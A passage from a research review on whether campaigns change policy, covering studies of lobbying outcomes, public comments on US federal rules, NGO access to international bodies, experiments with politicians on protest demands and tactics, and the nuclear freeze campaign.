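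*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying outcomes, avoids the bias towards famous successes. To get a random sample of the issues interest groups work on, the researchers drew organisations from the disclosure reports that lobbyists must file, giving the most active ones a greater chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides", and followed every issue for four years.

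Existing policy usually stayed in place. After two years, 68 issues had seen no change, 13 a modest change and 17 a significant one. After four years the figures were 58, 13 and 27. About 60% of issues had still seen no change, but two-thirds of the changes that did happen were significant, and lobbyists rarely won a small change and then built on it.

Baumgartner and colleagues report that resources account for less than five per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. One reason is that the two sides were usually evenly matched, because when one rich organisation got involved, another tended to oppose it. Resources seemed to matter more in the few lopsided contests. Defenders of existing policy who had much greater resources kept it on six issues out of seven, while challengers with a similar advantage won change on five out of twelve. Baumgartner and colleagues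 also warn that existing policy already reflects what wealthy groups won in the past, so a weak link between money and new victories does not mean that money has no influence.

The White House mattered far more. For a typical side defending existing policy, the estimated chance of keeping that policy for two years was 88% if the administration was not pushing for change and 29% if it was. Officials could also rescue a proposal that had failed elsewhere. Campaigners for a plan to allow cheap generic AIDS medicines in Africa succeeded by changing forum. Drug companies opposed the plan and Congress dropped it from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

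Campaigns that seek an agenda slot need to know whether attention leads to policy change. Many of the sides in Baumgartner and colleagues' study said they struggled to get anyone to notice their issue. But when the researchers scored how much attention each issue received from the media and government, they found no statistically significant relationship between attention and policy change.

| Attention to the issue | Issues | Issues with any policy change after four years | Share |
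|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 | 34% |
| High | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Very high | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The shares do rise with attention, and 98 issues may be too few to detect a moderate effect. Combining the top two rows and the bottom two gives 33% against 56%, but it's easy to find a gap by choosing the groups after seeing the numbers. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Three of the four very prominent issues that saw major change were presidential initiatives, which probably attracted attention because change was already likely.

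Baumgartner and colleagues scored only whether policy changed, so a group whose procedural ask was a hearing counted as having achieved nothing even if it got one. One of their cases resembles a mandate. Congress passed a law, with no votes against, that required the federal workplace safety agency to write rules on needle injuries in hospitals. Advocates then largely stopped lobbying on the issue. The campaign's success probably owed more to the lack of opposition than to the form of the demand.

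### Implications for blocking campaigns

These figures are encouraging for blocking campaigns but make their victories harder to interpret. Because existing policy lasted four years on 59% of the issues, a group that defeats six of ten proposals does about as well as the average defender. A group that wins a significant new rule in four of ten attempts does much better than the average group seeking one, although its record looks worse.

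Blocking campaigns also have advantages unrelated to their skill. They can win by raising doubts about cost or side effects, without agreeing on an alternative. Baumgartner and colleagues found that opponents of change almost always formed a single side, while people who wanted change split into rival sides on 22 issues. Extra resources also seemed to help defenders more than challengers. Moving from poor to rich relative to the opposition raised a defender's estimated chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%, and a challenger's from 17% to 32%. After four years, the challenger's advantage from extra resources had disappeared.

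The 59% figure probably overstates the chances of a campaign that forms in response to a dangerous bill. The sample includes many proposals that never came near a vote, while people usually organise against a bill when it starts to move. The odds are worse if the president supports the bill. On seven of the twelve issues where the administration was working to change existing policy, significant change followed within two years.

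A successful defence may also be temporary. Ten of the 68 issues without change after two years had significant change in the next two, and lobbying ended on only 11 of the 98 issues during the first two years of the study. The original team returned to the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues) to learn whether the winners were still winning and whether business had gained on citizen groups, but the abstract reports no results.

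Which side has the advantage depends on existing law. If a technology is unregulated, its makers defend existing policy, and campaigners for a limit face longer odds. Once a limit is in force, the campaigners become the defenders, but the transition is risky. American unions pressed for years for rules to protect workers from physical strain, and the Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election. Business groups fought the rules, and Congress revoked them early in the Bush administration.

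## Studies of public comments, advisory seats and access to international bodies

A federal agency wrote the rules on physical strain that Congress revoked. Agencies write most American law, and they must usually let the public comment on a draft before they issue a binding rule. This gives every campaign a minimal form of consultation. Because the drafts, comments and final rules are public, researchers can check what commenting achieved, which is much harder to do for a committee that meets in private.

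### How notice and comment works

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs the procedure, which Fan and Yao (2026) outline in *Who Gets Heeded?*:

1. The agency publishes a draft rule and invites responses.
2. Anyone may send written comments, and most agencies post them on a public website.
3. The agency must consider the comments. Courts have read the Act as requiring a reply to the significant ones, although the reply may be a refusal.
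4. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons.
5. Opponents can ask a court to review the rule, and judges can reject it if the agency arbitrarily ignored the evidence in front of it.

An agency's duty to reply to comments makes them worth more than testimony at a congressional hearing, because a legislator can ignore a witness without explaining why. But the agency can still refuse every request it receives if it gives reasons.

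Groups also lobby outside the comment period. As Yackee (2014) explains in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, lobbyists talk to regulators off the public record before a draft exists, and may shape the proposal or keep the subject off the agenda. A study that compares the draft with the final rule misses both kinds of influence.

### How often a comment changes a rule

*DOCKET* (2026), by Spangher, Peale and colleagues, is one of the largest studies of comments, covering 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. More than 30 million went to the Federal Communications Commission, mostly over net neutrality. The researchers used language models to match claims in comments to agencies' replies and to changes in the rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they replied to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They took wording directly from 26% of the comments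 matched to provisions they added and 11% of those matched to provisions they modified. These two percentages leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so a typical comment is less likely to have its wording adopted.

An agency's reply to a comment is poor evidence that the comment influenced the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often.

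Agencies also revise their drafts for reasons unrelated to comments, so these rates need a baseline. Fan and Yao examined 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and divided the drafts into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Within a single rulemaking the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance, with an odds ratio of 1.54 and a plausible range from 0.83 to 2.87. Some rulemakings may both attract many comments and be heavily redrafted. Most of the revisions concerned obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

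### Whose comments move the final rule

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American agency rules from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the share of business commenters rose. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found a similar pattern at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews rules. Among more than 1,500 rules, those lobbied only by business groups were more likely to change, but those lobbied only by public interest groups were not.

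The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord later found less uniform results. For *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, coders read about 10,000 comments on a random sample of 182 rules from 2005 to 2020 and recorded whether each rule changed as the commenter had asked.

| Type of commenter | Cases | Share that got the change they requested |
|---|---|---|
| State governments | 294 | 50% |
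| Trade associations | 894 | 45% |
| Non-governmental organisations, all kinds | 6,096 | 27% |
| Environmental groups | 130 | 18% |
| Individual businesses | 1,911 | 13% |
| Tribal governments | 179 | 9% |
| Community groups in polluted areas | 78 | 4% |

Businesses did badly when they wrote for themselves, while their associations did well. A single figure for "business" would hide this difference.

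The study's main subject was environmental justice, the concern that pollution falls most heavily on poor and minority communities. Judge-Lord took 12,257 rules from 40 agencies, each with a draft and a final version, and looked at the rules whose drafts never used the phrase. When commenters raised the issue, agencies added it to the final rule 33% of the time, compared with 4% when nobody did. Part of that gap arises because people raise environmental justice with agencies that already care about it. But the gap also appeared within the EPA, where the rates were 52% and 10%.

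This measure sets a low bar, as Judge-Lord acknowledges. In one case, several groups complained that the EPA had approved California's rules on airborne particles without considering environmental justice. The EPA agreed that the subject was important and added a fairly generic section about it, but did not change the substance of the rule. In the hand-coded sample, tribal governments and community groups got none of the changes they requested when their comments mentioned environmental justice. Agencies were fairly willing to adopt the movement's language, but the people most affected rarely got what they asked for. In Gamson's terms, this is closer to acceptance than to new advantages.

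### Long comments and mass letters

Many campaigns ask supporters to send an identical letter. In *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord traced more than 80% of 48 million comments to campaigns by 100 organisations. Lawyers tend to doubt that such letters help, because an agency is supposed to weigh reasons, not count votes. According to *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), 50,000 identical letters are in most cases worth no more than one.

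Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), written by one of the researchers and published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes an earlier version covering 21 rules. The researchers compared what commenters wanted with what changed on five points: who the rule covered, which substances it covered, what outcomes it required, its deadlines and its monitoring duties. Requests matched the changes 42% of the time when a company or organisation wrote its own comment, and 26% of the time for mass campaigns. The EPA acknowledged both kinds about equally often, but referred to an organisation's comment 14 times on average and to a mass campaign three times.

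The 16-point gap doesn't prove that detailed comments persuade agencies. Most mass campaigns wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter duties or later deadlines, which an agency may find easier to grant. Judge-Lord also objects to the comparison because long and short comments can support the same demands. At the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, lawyers write the long comments and a digital team collects the short ones. It would be more useful for a campaign to know whether its lawyers' comments succeed more often when it also submits mass comments.

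In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord grouped commenters into coalitions and scored each from −2, if the rule moved the opposite way, to 2, if the agency met most of its requests. There was little evidence that mass letters helped. A coalition of 15 environmental organisations gathered about 944,000 comments in support of a 2015 rule on which waters federal law protects, and scored 1. A coalition of three groups that gathered no letters on an air pollution rule also scored 1. When Judge-Lord compared the same organisations across different rules, those in public interest coalitions scored about 1.2 points lower when their coalition ran a mass campaign. Groups may launch campaigns when they expect to lose, so this probably doesn't mean that letters backfire.

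The number of organisations in a coalition was a better sign of success than the number of letters, although the link between coalition size and success was weaker in some versions of the analysis. Having different kinds of organisation in a coalition may also help. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies respond more to such coalitions.

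Language models now let anyone produce a long comment as easily as a form letter. Spangher and colleagues tested the quality of such comments by having models respond to proposed rules, and only 18% to 30% of the feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models criticised many parts of a proposal, but in general terms, with few citations and no personal experience. Most also favoured the government, agreeing with up to 68% of its claims and as few as 26% of those from labour unions. Instructing a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove this bias. A campaign that uses a model to draft comments may therefore submit long comments with the same weaknesses as short ones, and on some issues may argue the agency's side. The study did not test how officials respond to machine-written comments. At least seven federal agencies already use AI tools to help analyse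 comments, so these tools may also influence which arguments officials see.

### European consultations and international organisations

The European Commission consults the public on proposed laws, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments decide whether to adopt most of them, so a group that persuades the Commission may still lose later. Mass letters are also common in these consultations. Bruns (2025), in *Examining Mass Comment Campaigns in EU Public Consultations*, describes research by Quentin Bukold on such campaigns. Bruns likens the campaigns to spam but allows that they may express some part of public opinion.

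Heike Klüver and others have linked greater resources to greater influence in studies of lobbying in the European Union. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) cite this work in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, but their own results differ. They approached 900 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) involved in the United Nations, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States, and 423 completed the questionnaire. Each NGO rated its own influence on a scale from 1 to 10 and its opportunities to take part from none to many.

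Tallberg and colleagues think NGOs trade information for access. Officials need expertise and knowledge of what affected people want, so they let in NGOs that can supply it, and the NGOs present the information in a way that favours their cause. The results for the United Nations fit this account. NGOs that often supplied information rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than those that supplied none, and those with many opportunities to take part rated it 1.6 points higher than those with none. The difference associated with access was 3.3 points at the Environment Programme and 3.6 in the three regional bodies, where supplying information had no clear effect. Neither an NGO's staff size nor its efforts to mobilise public opinion made a consistent difference in any of these bodies. A French diplomat told the researchers that an NGO's message must be "calibrated so that it can fit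 into the diplomatic process".

Tallberg and colleagues conclude that access is more than symbolic. Their measure makes this hard to establish, because the same person rated both the NGO's access and its influence, and someone who attends many meetings may come to feel influential. They found no sign that some kinds of NGO, such as those that depend on members' fees, exaggerated their influence, but this check cannot detect exaggeration by NGOs with good access. The samples outside the United Nations were also small, with 55 NGOs for the Environment Programme and 57 for the regional bodies. The value of a seat also depends on what the body can decide, and the Internet Governance Forum cannot make binding decisions.

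### When officials invite their allies

Anyone can comment on a proposed US federal rule, but officials choose who sits on an advisory committee, and international bodies choose which NGOs to accredit. If they choose groups they already agree with, those groups will appear influential even if their participation changes nothing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups want seats on an advisory body and that officials already agree with 50 of them. The officials seat 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others. Later, 60% of the groups that officials agreed with and 10% of the others see policy move in the direction they wanted, whether or not they had a seat. That amounts to 25 of the 50 groups with seats and 10 of the 50 without. The seats seem to have raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, although they had no effect. If officials instead invite their harshest critics in order to quieten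 them, the seats will look less valuable than they are.

Judge-Lord's data suggest that agreeing with the agency matters a great deal even where anyone can take part. The most consistent predictor of a coalition's success was whether it supported the draft rule, and supporters scored about 1.5 points higher on the five-point scale. Agencies often adopt the draft unchanged, and when they revise it, they tend to move in a direction that its supporters also favour. The draft thus has some of the advantage that existing policy had in Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying. A campaign is better placed if it has persuaded an agency to propose a limit on a technology than if it first learns of a proposal when the comment period opens. The sample leaves out proposals that agencies withdrew, so it misses the best result for a campaign trying to block a rule.

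To isolate the effect of a seat, researchers would need officials to grant it for reasons unrelated to whether they agree with the recipient, for example by lottery. Without that, the most persuasive cases are those where a body moved towards critics it had no evident wish to please, as the EPA did when regulating mercury from power plants. Its first notice, in December 2000, discussed the risk only to the American population as a whole. A commenter from an Alaskan environmental group objected that Alaska Natives could be eating far more contaminated food than the agency assumed. After hundreds of thousands of comments and pressure from tribal governments, a revised draft acknowledged that Native Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and poorer people who fish for food might face greater danger. The George W. Bush administration, which was often in conflict with environmental justice advocates,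 published that draft. By 2011 the proposal contained five pages on vulnerable groups. The commenters had changed whose risk the agency measured, although Judge-Lord does not establish whether the limits on mercury became stricter as a result.

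## Experiments on how politicians and the public respond to demands

Officials don't grant advisory seats at random, but researchers can randomly assign politicians to see different versions of a protest. If one group then reacts more favorably than another, earlier sympathies are unlikely to be the reason, because random assignment spreads those roughly evenly across the groups. The experiments are less realistic than actual campaigns, though, because in most of them people react once, within minutes, to an invented event, and nobody has to act on what they promise.

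### The Belgian asylum march

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory that protests sway the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In spring 2015 they showed fictional television news reports to 269 elected Belgian politicians, about 65% of those they approached, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. Each politician watched two one-minute reports on a march in Brussels about the treatment of asylum seekers. The researchers varied the reports by combining strong and weak versions of Tilly's four features.

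After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how important they found the protest, how much they agreed with it, and whether they would act on it, for example by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points the strong version added to each rating.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Importance | Agreement | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, arrests | Calm, peaceful march | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
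| Unity | Some march about asylum, others for peace in Syria | One clear message | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, another to follow | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Only size and unity clearly moved all three ratings, since effects below 0.2 could be due to chance. Changing all four features from weak to strong raised intended action from 4.2 to 5.3. The politicians' own views mattered far more than the four features, which together added about one point. The model predicts an agreement score of 8.59 for the politicians most favourable to asylum seekers and 2.39 for those least favourable. Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the features' effect differed between left-wing and right-wing politicians.

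Every report opened with the same demand, for a more humane asylum policy with a shorter and clearer procedure, so the experiment can't show whether a different demand would have done better. The closest evidence is the unity result, in which adding the cause of peace in Syria to the march lowered the ratings, even though hardly any Belgian politician opposes it. This fits Fassiotto and Soule's finding that protests with focused messages get more attention from Congress. The strongest action politicians could choose was a formal step such as a parliamentary question, so the experiment measured attention at most.

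Mueller (2022), in *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes*, similarly found that in 97 real protests from several countries, crowds whose members agreed on their demands were more likely to win concessions. Mueller suggests that a movement with several causes should give each its own protest. It is unclear whether a march for both a hearing and a licensing law would count as divided, since both requests concern one problem.

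### Changing the demand

Elena Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a protest about housing in their municipality. The experiment varied the protest's size (10 or 500 people), its tactics (peaceful chanting, or some protesters squatting in an empty house) and its demand (that politicians convert a vacant office building into affordable housing, or that they "resolve the housing crisis"). The politicians then rated how likely they were to listen, to suggest a meeting and to raise the matter within their party.

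Peaceful protest raised the average of these ratings by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. A large crowd made politicians more likely to raise the matter in their party, but not to meet the protesters. The concrete demand made no clear difference to any of the three responses, and if anything slightly reduced willingness to listen. Leuschner suggests that politicians may have felt no need to hear more about a demand they already understood. Another possibility is that they filled in a policy themselves when they read the vague version, because Belgian local politicians know the housing debate. A campaign on an unfamiliar technology couldn't count on politicians to do the same.

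This experiment is the closest published test of procedural versus substantive demands, but it fits the question only loosely. One crowd demanded a specific result on housing and the other a vague one, and neither asked for a hearing or a seat on a housing committee.

*Asymmetric Responsiveness* (Leuschner, 2024) found that the content of protesters' demands mattered a great deal to how Swedish local politicians responded. The experiment described a school protest to 1,124 politicians. In half the descriptions, the protesters wanted more money for public schools and an end to the school-choice system. In the other half, they wanted more choice and more money for independent schools. Left-wing politicians were nearly as willing to suggest a meeting with the right-wing protesters as with the left-wing ones. However, they were very willing to put the issue on the local assembly's agenda for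 left-wing protesters and hardly willing to do so for right-wing ones. Right-wing politicians distinguished less between the two groups and were less responsive overall. Leuschner thinks they were less responsive partly because many of them doubt that protest is a useful way to influence decisions.

The comparison between meetings and agenda slots was exploratory, and the right-wing demand was probably the less popular of the two demands even on its own side. But the pattern makes sense, because a meeting takes an hour of a politician's time, while an assembly debate uses formal time and colleagues will ask why. Politicians seem to judge a request for an agenda slot by the policy they expect to follow from it. If so, a campaign may gain less than it hopes by asking for a debate instead of a rule, because officials who dislike the rule will expect the debate to lead to it.

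### Radical demands and moderate groups

One group in a movement can also demand a ban while another asks for something milder. Johnson and colleagues described this radical flank effect as working through officials' fear of the radicals, but most experiments have studied the public instead.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied an activist group's demands and tactics independently in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one version of this group and then about a moderate group, whose description never changed. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to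 end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and the radical ones included blocking traffic, damaging property and throwing stones.

In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand reduced average support for the group by 1.93 points, about twice the 0.95-point drop from radical tactics. The radical and moderate versions of the group had different names in that experiment, which may have influenced the result, but radical demands also reduced support in the climate experiment, where the name stayed the same.

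Support for the moderate group was about 5% higher in both experiments when the other group used radical tactics, apparently because marches and petitions looked more reasonable beside broken windows. The other group's demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. That counts against the idea that one group's call for a ban makes another group's request for licensing look sensible, at least to the public. A minister choosing whom to bargain with might react differently. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design made a contrast effect more likely, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession.

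Other researchers have had mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, used fake newspaper articles about a campus dispute over sustainable catering in Britain and an anti-fracking movement in the United States. A radical wing increased support for the moderates in the British experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the American one. A much larger French experiment, with 8,001 people, found no benefit to moderates. According to *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, more extreme actions, such as blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure, also reduced support for the activists and for climate policies like a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

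### Does extreme action damage the cause?

In experiments, disruption fairly consistently makes activists unpopular. In a survey of 13,301 Australians, reported in *An experimental study of support for protest causes and tactics*, people were more likely to oppose protesters who stopped traffic or fought the police than those who marched peacefully, whatever the issue. But the cause can also affect support. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that Dutch respondents supported the same action more when the protesters were critical of environmental policy than when they were in favour of it.

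Findings are more mixed on whether the cause also loses support. The French experiment found that it did. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found that people judged climate activists harshly for obstruction but supported their demands as much as before. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults in which the activists also lost support but the climate cause did not.

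The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive protest and so has a stake in the answer, argues that nearly all the evidence of backlash comes from such experiments. Its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* points out that in real life people encounter a protest many times, over days or weeks and through different media. That is a fair objection to treating the experiments as forecasts. But in studies of real protests, it is hard to separate the effect of the protest from that of other news.

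In the best-known example, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for about a week in November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) analysed nationally representative surveys, with 1,415 respondents, from before and after the protests. According to the Climate Emergency Fund, support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

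The protests were not randomly assigned, so there was no comparison group of Britons who had missed them. They also coincided with the United Nations climate conference COP27. The researchers attributed a rise in support for climate policies mainly to the conference, because the rise was not associated with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. That check makes their main result more credible, but someone who started following climate news that month could have noticed both organisations and warmed to the more familiar one. The result also concerns tactics, because Just Stop Oil did not change its demand between the two surveys. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found that the group had won a great deal of media coverage but only limited success beyond it.

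### The missing experiment

No known published experiment randomly assigns some people a request for a hearing or inquiry and others a request for a specific rule, though one may exist. Studies of messages about AI have varied other things. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants before and after they read a packet of articles. Some packets described AI in human terms and some did not, and one collected articles on severe risks to society. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts on safety, but that the data were too weak to establish an effect.

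An experiment comparing letters that make different requests of legislators should judge every letter by the same later outcome, because counting how many legislators agree to each request would favour the easier one. Suppose a campaign sends legislators three versions of a letter about dangerous pathogens. Some months later, a different organisation asks every recipient to co-sponsor the same bill.

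| First letter | Agreed to its request | Later co-sponsored the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hearing | 40% | 6% |
| Asks for the rule in the bill | 10% | 9% |
| Gives information, asks for nothing | n/a | 5% |

On the bill, the letter asking for a hearing added one percentage point to the effect of information alone, and the letter asking for the rule added four. Real results could just as easily favor the hearing letter, if legislators become more willing to act after sitting through a hearing.

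Experiments need to vary difficulty separately from the kind of ask, because both procedural asks and substantive demands can be easy or hard to grant. Four requests would cover the combinations: a single hearing, an official inquiry with a deadline and the power to compel evidence, a duty on companies to publish a safety plan, and a ban. Former legislators could first rate how hard each would be to grant. If they rated the inquiry and the publication duty about equally hard, comparing responses to those two would come much closer to isolating the effect of the kind of ask.

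Experiments should measure legislators' actions, such as granting a meeting, requesting a hearing, signing a bill or casting a vote, and score access and policy separately. A parallel survey of the public could use separate questions for each kind of demand. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI on separate scales, but neither scale covers hearings or inquiries.

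Sample size is the main practical obstacle. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² people per group. Distinguishing a 20% rate of meetings from a 30% rate requires about 290 legislators per letter. Distinguishing 2% co-sponsorship from 4% requires about 1,140, so three letters would need about 3,400, or nearly half of all state legislators in the United States. Because committee members talk to each other, researchers would also have to send the same letter to a whole committee, which would provide less information than the same number of legislators assigned individually.

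Local councils are easier to recruit, as the Belgian and Swedish studies showed, and there are hundreds of them. But councils have no say over AI models or pathogen research, so the request would have to concern something they control, such as facial recognition cameras in public places. The method can't be used with international bodies, because few treaty conferences take place in a decade and no campaign would choose at random what to ask of one.

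## Case histories from arms control: the nuclear freeze and three treaty campaigns

The evidence from arms control comes from the histories of four campaigns that combined demands and procedure in different ways. The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. The campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons each wanted a treaty banning the weapon, and each got one after its allies moved the issue to a forum where opponents had no veto. Because these cases are famous, they can show how changing forums works, but not how often it works.

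### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. This was a substantive demand, but fairly moderate for the peace movement. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that the main peace groups were already promoting a halt by the United States alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree to a halt if the groups asked both countries to stop.

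Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72% support for a nuclear freeze. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot.

The campaign had planned to build local support for several years before going to Congress, but politicians moved first. An aide to Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, told the broadcaster WGBH that Markey's office had studied the movement in early 1982 to see whether the idea had political potential. In March, Markey and his allies introduced a freeze resolution in the House of Representatives, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced the same text in the Senate.

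The resolution weakened the demand by saying that the two governments should "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze (the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* reprints the text). That is closer to a negotiating mandate than to a rule, and the mandate was weak because the resolution had no legal force. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, writes that Forsberg had never intended her proposal as legislation, and that the campaign had little choice but to go along.

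President Reagan objected that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would be dangerous for the United States. He backed an alternative by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, in which a freeze would come only after both sides had cut their forces to equal and much lower levels. This let members of Congress vote for a "freeze" while supporting the president's arms build-up. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes a memo in which the White House aide James Cicconi argued that the administration would "win the propaganda battle" by adopting the campaign's language.

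Three votes followed.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Non-binding resolution for a freeze followed by reductions | Lost, 204 to 202, and the alternative backed by the White House passed |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Amended freeze resolution, also non-binding | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Freeze amendment to a bill on the debt ceiling | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

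One member changing sides would have tied the first vote, which gave local groups a clear target for the November 1982 elections. Supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats, although Markey's aide thought the economy was the bigger issue. In the 1983 debate, opponents mainly tried to delay the resolution and load it with amendments. Under one amendment, the freeze would end if the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on reductions within a set period. After the vote, both supporters and opponents claimed victory.

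About a week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Maar takes this as proof that much of the support was rhetorical. Markey's aide defended the members who had voted for both the freeze and the MX, arguing that the freeze applied to both countries and the Soviet Union was still building. Either way, voting for the resolution had committed members to very little. In December 1983 the campaign decided to press Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and new missiles, provided the Soviet Union also stopped. It lost supporters in Congress because members could no longer back the freeze and vote for the MX.

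Freeze supporters forced the vote in the Republican-controlled Senate to get every senator on record before an election year, though they did not expect to win. In theory, putting legislators on record is one advantage of substantive demands.

In the middle of the House debate, on 23 March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be an effective reply to the freeze campaign. Reagan could now offer his own promise of safety from nuclear war, and Maar thinks this took away the campaign's momentum. The campaign did not lose momentum at once. Markey's aide had expected the resolution to lose votes because of the speech, but House liberals ridiculed the plan and attacked the administration harder.

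By the end of 1984, the campaign had asked for a halt by both superpowers and won hearings, weeks of debate and one resolution without legal force, but no binding rule. The Senate could block legislation, and the president could decline to negotiate. The Soviet government could also have refused, but it publicly proposed freezes of its own, which did little to help the campaign in Washington. Reagan alleged that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it.

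### Did the freeze campaign fail?

Rochon and Mazmanian compare the freeze with the hazardous waste movement and count the freeze as a failure. The votes up to 1984 support that judgment. But Congress voted only on advice to negotiate, never on Forsberg's demand, so the case is poor evidence that a substantive demand fails where a procedural ask would succeed.

Wittner and Maar argue that the campaign succeeded because it pushed Washington into arms control. Their best evidence is that the White House took it seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group that included the Defense Department and the CIA, and had told its members to attack the freeze around the country. In April 1982, soon after the resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he announced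 that talks on strategic weapons would open the following month. Cortright adds that members of Congress, under pressure from voters who supported the freeze, demanded progress in the talks and a more moderate American position.

The memos show that officials feared the campaign, but they are weaker evidence that it changed policy. By Maar's own account, the administration had announced the strategic talks in the autumn of 1981, when the campaign was still small. In March 1982, 43% of people in a *Newsweek* poll had not heard of the campaign. Reagan also had older reasons to seek arms cuts. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, notes that in 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and that he believed an arms build-up would bring the Soviet Union to accept deep cuts. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit,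 since it had lost its strength before the 1984 election and the major treaties came later. He also warns that former members wrote much of the movement's history. Cortright, for example, led a disarmament group at the time.

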